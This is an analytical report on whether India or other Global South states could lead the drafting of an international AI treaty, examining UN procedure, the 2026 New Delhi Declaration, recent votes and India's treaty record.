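# Could India and other Global South states lead the drafting of an international AI treaty?

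## What would it mean to lead the drafting of an AI treaty, and have talks begun?

An international AI treaty would be a binding agreement in which states accept common duties on how companies and governments build, sell and use artificial intelligence. No treaty of that kind has worldwide reach. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The council's 46 members wrote it with the European Union and eleven other states. Five of the eleven were Latin American, none was African, and India was not among them. Globally, governments have so far preferred voluntary statements, such as the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026.

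During 2026, more governments began to call for a binding agreement on AI. Some want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Many governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, taken as a political grouping) care more about getting computing power, models, data and chips on terms they can afford. If treaty talks open, one of these countries or a bloc of them might lead, such as India, a small island state, the African Union or the Group of 77, through which more than 130 developing countries negotiate at the UN.

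Leading the drafting of a treaty involves three jobs: getting the subject onto the UN's agenda, writing the text that everybody else then has to amend, and bringing in the governments without which the treaty would change very little. A state can do one of these well and fail at the others.

### How a treaty gets written

Treaty talks at the UN normally start with a mandate, usually a General Assembly resolution, that sets up a negotiating body and fixes its subject, deadline and voting rules. Any of the 193 member states can propose such a resolution. Each state has one vote, so one with no AI industry has the same vote as the United States, and developing countries together hold most of the votes. A simple majority is enough to pass the resolution unless the Assembly treats the matter as an "important question", which requires two thirds.

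African states have used this route recently. In November 2024 Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, introduced a text that set up a committee to draft a UN tax convention. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved it with 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

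Much of the fighting over a mandate is about its scope. A mandate limited to AI for development would rule out a proposal that companies test frontier models before release, while one limited to catastrophic risk would rule out a proposal for data centres in Africa. So the state that drafts the mandate settles a good part of the treaty before the first session opens.

The negotiating committee is usually open to every member state. It elects a chair and a bureau, a small steering group whose seats are shared among the UN's regional groups, so African, Asian and Latin American states can count on places. Attending the talks is harder, because sessions run for a week or two at a time over several years, and much of the work happens in parallel groups that a small delegation cannot all attend.

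The chair chooses who runs the working groups, decides when each issue is discussed, and often writes the compromise text near the end, but has no extra vote. Large powers tend not to trust one another to chair, so the post often goes to a diplomat from a smaller state. Rena Lee of Singapore presided over the talks on the 2023 high-seas treaty, and Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria over those on the UN cybercrime convention. To hold the post, a country needs a patient ambassador whom both sides can accept, but it does not need computing power.

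Then the chair, the UN secretariat, or a group of states that arrives with text ready has to produce a first draft. Diplomats call this holding the pen. Wording in the draft tends to stay unless somebody works to remove it, and anyone who wants to add wording has to win support for it. Expertise starts to matter here. Any foreign ministry can write a duty to share benefits, but writing a duty to test models above some level of capability takes people who know what the tests measure. Many of those people work for the companies that the duty would bind, or for the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

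As delegations propose changes, the secretariat puts wording that lacks agreement in square brackets, often with the alternatives side by side, such as "shall" and "should" or "on concessional terms" and "on mutually agreed terms". Late in the talks, the chair settles the bracketed wording in packages, so that one side gives up a phrase in return for another. A bloc that holds together can keep its wording in brackets until the last night, which gives it something to trade. A small state on its own can rarely do this unless the committee works by consensus.

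Consensus means that a text passes if no state formally objects, so any participant can block it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, makes a two-thirds vote the default for adopting a text at a conference. Some mandates require negotiators to try for consensus first and vote if it fails. Voting suits Global South states because they outnumber the others, but adopting a text doesn't bind any state, so those that are outvoted can decline to join the treaty.

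Each government must still sign the treaty and then ratify it under its own constitution, which in the United States takes the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The drafters decide which states, or how many, must ratify before the treaty enters into force, and it binds only those that have ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including India and the United States, have never ratified. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 required ratification by any 50 states and is in force, but it binds no state that has nuclear weapons.

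An AI treaty would face the same choice, with less room to maneuver than either. Limits on frontier models would mean little unless the United States and China ratified them, since the leading developers are there. Duties to share computing power or know-how also depend on those two countries, which have most of both, so a majority vote at the UN in New York could not secure either the limits or the sharing without them. The American position is fairly clear for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

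### What the UN has set up so far

AI has not reached the first of these stages, but the UN has two new AI bodies, both created by General Assembly resolution 79/325. States adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, after talks facilitated by Spain and Costa Rica.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence on the technology's opportunities and risks. Its 40 members, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, IT-Online reported. The Assembly had to vote on their appointment, which it approved by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The Panel can tell governments that current safeguards are not keeping up with the growth in AI's capabilities, as it did in its preliminary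 report in mid-2026, but it has no power to draft rules.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations says its purpose is to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons. The topics listed in paragraph 4 of the resolution include safe and trustworthy systems, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights and human oversight. They also include open-source software, open AI models and gaps in capacity, with explicit mention of high-performance computing in developing countries. Developing countries' concerns have therefore been on the agenda from the beginning, at the same rank as safety. But the Dialogue has no treaty text to amend or adopt, and it produces only a summary by its two co-chairs.

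The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers.

In their summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses, the co-chairs named four areas of "emerging convergence":

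- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
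- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

A lead state could build a preamble from this list, and perhaps a chapter on capacity. None of the four points is a limit on frontier AI. In his address to the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety and "red lines" first among his priorities, followed by capacity and transparency, according to IISD. The co-chairs' list has a separate point on capacity but none on red lines.

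The consultation before the meeting supports this. From January 2026 the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in all regions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported. The call was open, so the results reflect the priorities of those who chose to respond. Not all the governments were from the Global South, and ranking capacity-building first doesn't mean rejecting safety. Still, only governments vote in a negotiating committee, not the companies, academics and campaigners who ranked safety first.

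In more than five hundred submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had already urged states in January to plan the first two Dialogues as one process and use the months between them to develop firmer areas of agreement and more structured inputs. That would bring the Dialogue closer to producing text, but it would still need a mandate from the Assembly before anyone could negotiate.

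### Has anyone tabled a mandate?

Calls for an AI treaty became more explicit in the autumn. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. The clearest call came from Türkiye. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 22 September President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan described a common legal framework as "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN International Convention on Artificial Intelligence. In November Guterres asked countries for a global framework within a year.

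A speech does not open negotiations, and there has been no publicly known draft resolution since then to start talks on a general AI treaty. The AI draft that divided the Assembly this autumn came from Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. It has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Press accounts of the draft do not mention treaty talks.

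The vote is still the best available indication of how states might vote on a mandate for treaty talks. In late November the Second Committee approved the draft by 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions depending on the report. India, Brazil, Egypt and China voted in favour, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, called it an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had begun substantive discussions. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions.

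Seventy-nine yes votes is a low count for a text about AI and development. The Group of 77 alone has more than 130 members, so a large part of it did not vote yes. At the same meeting the committee approved a draft on trade and development by 134 to three, which suggests that the problem was this text or its sponsor and had little to do with a general split over development. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained, citing the lack of secured money for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

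A majority of that size can be enough to open treaty talks. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 for another Russian draft, which started work on the cybercrime convention. Five years later it adopted the finished text without a vote. A state that wanted a mandate for AI treaty talks could therefore get one over Western objections, though it would be in a much stronger position with the support of the whole Group of 77.

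The talks on autonomous weapons show how a consensus rule can block a treaty. States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The convention's conference in Geneva fell short of a treaty mandate in November 2026 because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates agreed only to more talks and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Yet the issue had wide support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, counts more than four fifths of the UN's members behind a General Assembly resolution on the subject. If a developing country drafts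 an AI mandate and accepts a consensus rule in the hope of keeping the United States in the talks, it gives the United States the same power to block a treaty.

### The calendar for 2027

The Russian draft goes to the full General Assembly in December 2026. The second Global Dialogue follows in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as the Dialogue's co-chairs. This is the second year running that a small developing country has shared the chair. On 21 and 22 June, Switzerland will host the next in the series of AI summits, in Geneva. Britain, which holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants to use it to seek a single set of global AI principles and standards, Jahangir and Hendrix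 report.

None of these meetings can open treaty negotiations without a mandate from the Assembly. The Assembly can take up a draft resolution at any time in its session, but its committees do most of their work on resolutions in October and November. A state that missed this autumn's round would normally propose a mandate the following autumn, just as the year that Guterres gave governments runs out.

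## What did India's AI Impact Summit agree?

India has already won support from the United States, China, Russia and the European Union for a single text on AI, without a UN mandate. Ninety countries have endorsed the text, the AI Impact Summit Declaration, usually known as the New Delhi Declaration. It was the main text of the summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023 and that continued in Seoul and Paris. The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country.

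Part of a lead state's job is to bring in the governments that matter, and the Declaration is the best evidence so far that India could do this for a treaty. That evidence is limited, however, because those governments accepted very little.

### What the endorsers signed up to

The full text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has fewer than a thousand words. It consists of a preamble followed by seven short chapters, which the summit called chakras, or pillars. In each chapter, the endorsing governments explain why a subject matters, then mention a document or project connected with the summit.

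| Pillar | What the endorsers do | Document or project |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | take note of | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | take note of | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | recognize the development of | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | take note of | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
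| Access for social empowerment | take note of the development of | an unnamed platform for sharing lessons on adopting AI |
| Human capital | take note of | guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | recognize; take note of | guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |

The Declaration uses some of the weakest verbs in diplomacy. "Take note of" occurs six times. The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. On that reading, ninety countries have endorsed the Declaration without endorsing the Charter, its main document on access to AI resources. "We recognize" also occurs six times and is slightly stronger. Governments that recognize the importance of affordable access accept that it matters, but they don't have to provide it.

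The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text and "non-binding" three times. Most of these describe the projects, but one is about companies. In the pillar on trust, governments recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which they mention before "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". Two statements come closest to promises, though it is hard to see how a government could break either. In the preamble, the endorsers say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and in the conclusion they say they remain committed to their shared aspirations.

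The Declaration imposes no duties, commits no money, sets no deadlines and creates no body to follow up on it. It does not mention the UN's new Scientific Panel or Global Dialogue, although the first Dialogue was less than five months away. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls this omission "particularly striking". The Declaration also contains no request that governments take the Delhi agenda to the UN.

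The Declaration is not a treaty. It has no clauses on ratification or entry into force, and it lists governments as endorsers, a term with no legal consequence. EU officials filed it under the heading "Approval of a non-binding instrument", according to the record in the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

Governments and companies announced large sums in Delhi, but none of them through the Declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), puts the investment announcements at more than $200 billion. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and its rival Adani $100 billion by 2035, mostly for India's own data centres and their energy supply. The United States announced a $200 million AI package for the Indo-Pacific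 and a new World Bank fund for AI adoption, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Poorer countries may benefit from the American offers, but the United States sets the terms and can end its own programmes at any time.

### From safety to security

The earlier summit declarations weren't binding either, but their subject was different. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including India, and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. At Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU backed the creation of more AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and a network to connect them. The corresponding sentence in the Delhi text is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It is unclear from the sentence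 whose security is meant or what might threaten it.

Singh and colleagues counted the references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration and found fifteen at Bletchley, fourteen at Seoul, six at Paris and none at Delhi. The words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the Delhi declaration either.

Participants did discuss safety at the summit itself. DGA Group reported much discussion of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI at side meetings, though leaders and executives hardly mentioned these in the main public sessions. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives a milder account, in which safety persists as a practical matter of testing and standards. That may describe the panels well, but a delegate drafting a treaty would find more wording on frontier models in the three-year-old Bletchley text than in anything the ninety endorsers agreed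 to in Delhi.

### How the text took shape

EU member states received notice on 15 January that the European Commission intended to join discussions on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February they had a draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is almost identical to the final text. Later edits corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", and filled in the list of endorsers. All ten uses of "voluntary" were already in the draft. Any bargaining over the substance therefore took less than four weeks for the EU and ended before the leaders arrived.

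The Declaration came out a day late, on 21 February, because India was still seeking signatures. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the summit's last day that he had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

The February draft is marked "revised" on its cover page, so at least one earlier version existed, but none is publicly known. DGA Group, which gives the best account of the changes, reports that some provisions were "softened under external pressure". The Trusted AI Commons was originally called the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during the negotiations. The word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the final text. The February draft already has the new name and lacks the word,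 so both decisions were made before 10 February.

DGA Group does not identify the governments that applied the pressure. The United States is an obvious candidate. It had refused to sign the Paris statement, which had "inclusive" in its title, and in June 2025 it removed "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Britain had also renamed its institute, changing "Safety" to "Security". This evidence is circumstantial, though. According to Singh and colleagues, the Indian government had decided well before the summit to move away from frontier risk and towards practical uses of AI, so it needed little persuading. It could have dropped the wording on its own initiative, either from conviction or because it expected objections.

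### What the attached projects provide

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the obvious starting point for a treaty on access. According to the Declaration, it is meant to widen access to the basic resources for building AI, help countries develop systems that suit local needs, and make their AI sectors more resilient. Singh and colleagues take "resources" to include computing power, datasets and open-source models, which is close to what many developing countries ask for at the UN. But the Charter is voluntary, so it gives no country a claim to these resources, sets no price for computing time and obliges nobody to offer it. By April 2026, 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed the Charter, and there is little public evidence of activity under it since.

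The Trusted AI Commons is closer to an institution. Its founding framework, as summarised in *India AI Summit* from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, provides for an open repository of tools that governments can use to check AI systems, including benchmarks, auditing methods and guides to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group meets informally twice a year. A ministry in Tanzania, for example, could use the shared benchmarks to test an AI system for fairness before buying it, which it might not be able to do on its own. By February, UNICEF and twenty-two countries, including Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria, had endorsed the Commons, but the United States had not.

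When the summit closed, the repository had not opened to the public. The OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) lists contributions to it among the key projects of members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, but it is unclear whether much has come of this. If the Commons does gather a large set of tools, it could matter more to a treaty than the Charter, because a duty to test AI systems is of little use to a country without the means to test them. Governments could use the tools to check for bias in a welfare system or for much more serious dangers.

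The Global AI Impact Commons, by contrast, went online at the summit. It is a collection of cases where AI has already helped farmers, patients, students or courts. Each case is written up in the same format, with its results, its partners, and the staff and money it required. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the shared common-law tradition and modest requirements make the system easy to copy in African countries, where a pilot is under way. Singh and colleagues think well of the idea, though Carnegie India helped to build it. They also say the Commons lacks a permanent institutional home, stable funding, staff to check and update entries, and any record of failed projects.

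Companies made the fourth set of pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve how they test models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage studies in 2025, so for them the first pledge mostly continues what they were doing. The language pledge adds more. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "clear, albeit nonbinding" requirement that took years of research and advocacy to win. Better testing across languages could also improve safety, since a model that refuses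 a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa or Tamil.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the Delhi commitments contained "no overt mention" of earlier efforts to coordinate governments on AI risk.

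Support shrank as the documents became more specific. Ninety countries endorsed the Declaration, but only 20 to 25 governments and organisations signed each of the Charter, the Trusted AI Commons, the principles on reskilling and an alliance on inclusion. Part of the gap may exist because countries had less reason to sign documents from working groups they hadn't joined. Reluctance also played some part. According to DGA Group, the EU held back from certain projects that it thought duplicated the UN's work. The Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary library of testing tools, attracted fewer than a quarter of the Declaration's endorsers, so the Declaration's total is a poor guide to how many would accept a binding duty.

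### Who is on the list

The number of endorsers kept changing. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 countries on the day of publication. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87, together with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which makes 90 countries and 92 endorsers. Some accounts, including that of Singh and colleagues, give 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, which counts those two twice. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, so at least 28 of them have not endorsed the text.

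The Global North is overrepresented on the list of endorsers, although the summit was meant to represent the Global South. All 27 members of the EU endorsed the text, but only 12 of the African Union's 55 did: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. Nigeria and South Africa are missing, and so is the African Union, although its Commission had endorsed the Paris statement a year earlier. Roughly 40 of the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 endorsed the text, but Pakistan and Barbados did not. Türkiye, which has since called for a UN convention on AI, did not endorse it either.

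The reasons for these absences are unclear and may not be hostile. Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, so it had no general objection to the summit. Some governments may have lacked the staff to clear a text in time, or seen little point in it. But a lead state at the UN would depend on the votes of the African Group and the Group of 77, and in Delhi India won support from a larger share of rich countries than of either group.

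### Did India convene, or just ask for little?

MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) calls the result "a diplomatic victory". Singh and colleagues go further, arguing that it shows a Global South country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad assent. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the fact that powers as far apart as the United States, China, Russia and the EU endorsed one text. It also welcomes the text's attention to spreading AI widely, which the think tank expects to bring most of the long-term economic gains.

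Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the same breadth as evidence against the Declaration. She told reporters that the United States signing in Delhi, after refusing to sign in Paris, shows that the agenda is "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying the most important thing was that there were any at all.

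The Paris statement had the support of 58 countries but not of the United States or Britain, both of which endorsed the Delhi text. Kak's explanation fits the American case well. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said on the summit's final day that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The same day, the United States and India issued a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India can therefore infer from the American signature what Washington will accept. Brookings interprets the signature in much the same way, as possible openness to voluntary cooperation alongside opposition to binding rules.

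Soft wording does not explain why Britain signed the Delhi text. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement because it gave too little clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, and the Delhi text has even less on governance and only one vague sentence on security. India's importance as a market and partner probably played a part, as did the awkwardness of snubbing the host. Those advantages would carry over to a treaty conference.

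China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration doesn't show whether it would accept India as the author of rules on Chinese developers. China was "all but absent" from the summit, in Perrigo's words, as it fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India also used the summit to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China. China still signed the declaration, but it gave up nothing by doing so.

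Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a more basic objection to Perrigo. Since frontier AI comes almost entirely from two countries, he argued, the others have no leverage to force a global conversation. India attracted the AI companies' chief executives with its market and engineers, and came away with investment and two voluntary pledges. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes that exchange as part of a trend in which Global South countries offer their resources, land and populations to help AI companies grow. India could in principle have asked for more, such as computing time for poorer countries, and so learned whether its market is worth as much to these companies as it appears to be.

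A future treaty drafter could reuse some of the Declaration's wording. Negotiators like to reuse "agreed language", phrases that governments have already accepted elsewhere, because it is awkward to oppose words one has endorsed. In the Declaration, the United States and China both recognized "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" for all countries. A developing country could propose that phrase for a treaty's preamble, and both might find it hard to object. If it tried to turn the phrase into a duty, their delegates could cite the Declaration's next sentence, which calls the framework for providing access "voluntary and non-binding".

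## Does India want a binding AI treaty, and could it draft one?

No Indian official appears to have publicly asked for a binding AI treaty. Since 2025, India's ministers and ambassadors have asked for a larger role in writing AI rules, help building capacity, and common standards on a few technical points. They have left open whether any of this should be binding, so India would have to go beyond its current position before it led treaty talks.

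India's ability to lead the drafting is less in doubt than its desire for a binding treaty. It has drafted treaties, chaired difficult negotiations and hosted a treaty body for years. It could probably write a chapter on access to AI with little outside help, but its experts would find a chapter on frontier models difficult.

### What India has asked for

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" in AI (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix). According to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), he meant both a country's own models and its choices about how to deploy them.

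In a negotiation, India could use that principle in opposite ways. It could demand access to chips, because a country that can't buy them can't build its own models. It could also reject a proposal to let an international body decide which models a country may train or release. Jaishankar didn't have to choose between these uses, because nobody had given him a draft text to respond to.

Earlier that week, Jaishankar had chaired a meeting of "like-minded" Global South countries in New York and told them that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Other leaders were by then asking for international oversight of frontier AI. Jaishankar asked for greater inclusion of the Global South and for human-centric governance, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). India does not appear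 to have joined Türkiye's call for a convention.

India had spoken more fully about the UN's role at the first Global Dialogue in July. According to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that the Dialogue had to take place at the UN and described it as a place for making decisions, though it has no power to make any. He wanted AI governance to rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. But ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) reported that he also said the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governance, and that developing countries need more support to do this. India could use this position to argue for treaty talks that begin with capacity, or for postponing talks.

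India has also been careful about the limits of the new UN bodies. In June its ambassador in New York, Harish Parvathaneni, told the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel that their work should stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". That mandate is to review evidence and does not include making rules. In the same speech, he aligned India with the statement Uruguay delivered for the Group of 77 (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

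India has described the dangers in more detail on military and security questions, but it has not asked for new law. In the Security Council in September 2025, the senior diplomat Sibi George recalled Modi's call for standards that address risks, promote innovation and make AI's benefits accessible to all, according to the official text, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025). A year later, Jaishankar co-chaired a session on AI and maritime security with the Greek foreign minister. He warned that autonomous systems at sea make it harder to tell who carried out an attack and leave commanders less time to decide, according to *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (IANS, 2026). He proposed relying on the UN Charter and the existing law of the sea, along with more transparency, confidence-building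 and technical cooperation.

Modi has twice been more specific. In December 2023 he told a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi that the world needed a framework for the ethical use of AI, comparable to existing international agreements, including a protocol for testing and deploying high-risk and frontier tools. This was a strong opening for any state that wanted limits on frontier AI, but Indian officials seem to have dropped the idea, and the New Delhi Declaration did not include it. In July 2025 Modi asked the BRICS countries for global standards to verify where digital content comes from, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. A technical body could set such standards without a treaty.

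India's IT ministry also concluded, in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, that the country needs no separate AI law for now because existing laws already cover many of the harms. The ministry relied mainly on voluntary measures by companies and listed "innovation over restraint" among its seven principles. A month earlier, Jaishankar had similarly recommended home-grown tools and self-assessment protocols and spoken of India's special responsibility, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape* (2025). India would find it awkward to demand binding safety tests for foreign companies while preferring self-assessment for its own. It would find it easier to support duties to share computing power, because it would expect to gain from them.

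None of this means India opposes international rules. In October 2025 Jaishankar said that India had "consistently advocated" for global AI governance and wanted to help set the international agenda, according to LatestLY's *Have consistently advocated for global AI governance* (2025). But "governance" in Indian speeches covers summits, standards and shared principles as well as law, and so far India has offered only the first three.

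Jaishankar's most recent speech on the subject suggests some doubt that tight control of AI would work. He spoke on 3 December 2026 at a conference co-hosted by his ministry, according to Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), and contrasted AI with nuclear and space technology, which a few governments once kept to themselves. Today "there's no Sputnik moment", he said, because companies sell new technology widely and open-source work spreads it further. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* reports that he gave the Houthis' use of AI as an example. He was talking about the use of AI, which spreads much faster than the ability to build the best models, and he wasn't discussing a treaty. The science academies of the BRICS countries, meeting under India's chairmanship, wrote in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability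 "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". That concentration makes limits on frontier models seem more feasible than they do in Jaishankar's account.

### The treaties India refused

India's reputation as a difficult treaty partner comes mostly from nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other state that joins must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections that the five recognised powers do not have to accept. India took part in the negotiations but never signed, arguing that the treaty permanently divides states into two classes. It exploded its own nuclear device in 1974.

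The test ban is a less straightforward case, because India had wanted one. Its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution supporting talks on a ban. By 1996 it opposed the treaty those talks had produced. It objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarmament and could keep improving their weapons through laboratory experiments and computer simulations. It also resented being named among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, which it regarded as pressure on a sovereign decision.

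The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The episode suggests that India may sponsor a treaty early on and still not sign it.

India had different reasons for staying out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The Council of Europe drafted the 2001 convention without India, and Indian officials have also objected to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another with the consent of whoever may lawfully disclose it, without going through the government there. These objections should have mattered less in the UN's own cybercrime talks, which included India from the start. Yet India did not sign the UN convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October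 2025.

In December 2023, India voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and that vote ought to worry supporters of an AI treaty more than any other. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the weapons and report on them. It passed by 152 to four, with Russia, Belarus and Mali also voting against. India argued that these weapons belonged in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the main military powers sit, and that a parallel process would duplicate its work. The convention's consensus rule also gives India a veto. India opposed the resolution even though it created no inspections or unequal classes of state. It abstained on a follow-up resolution a year later, so its opposition may have softened a little.

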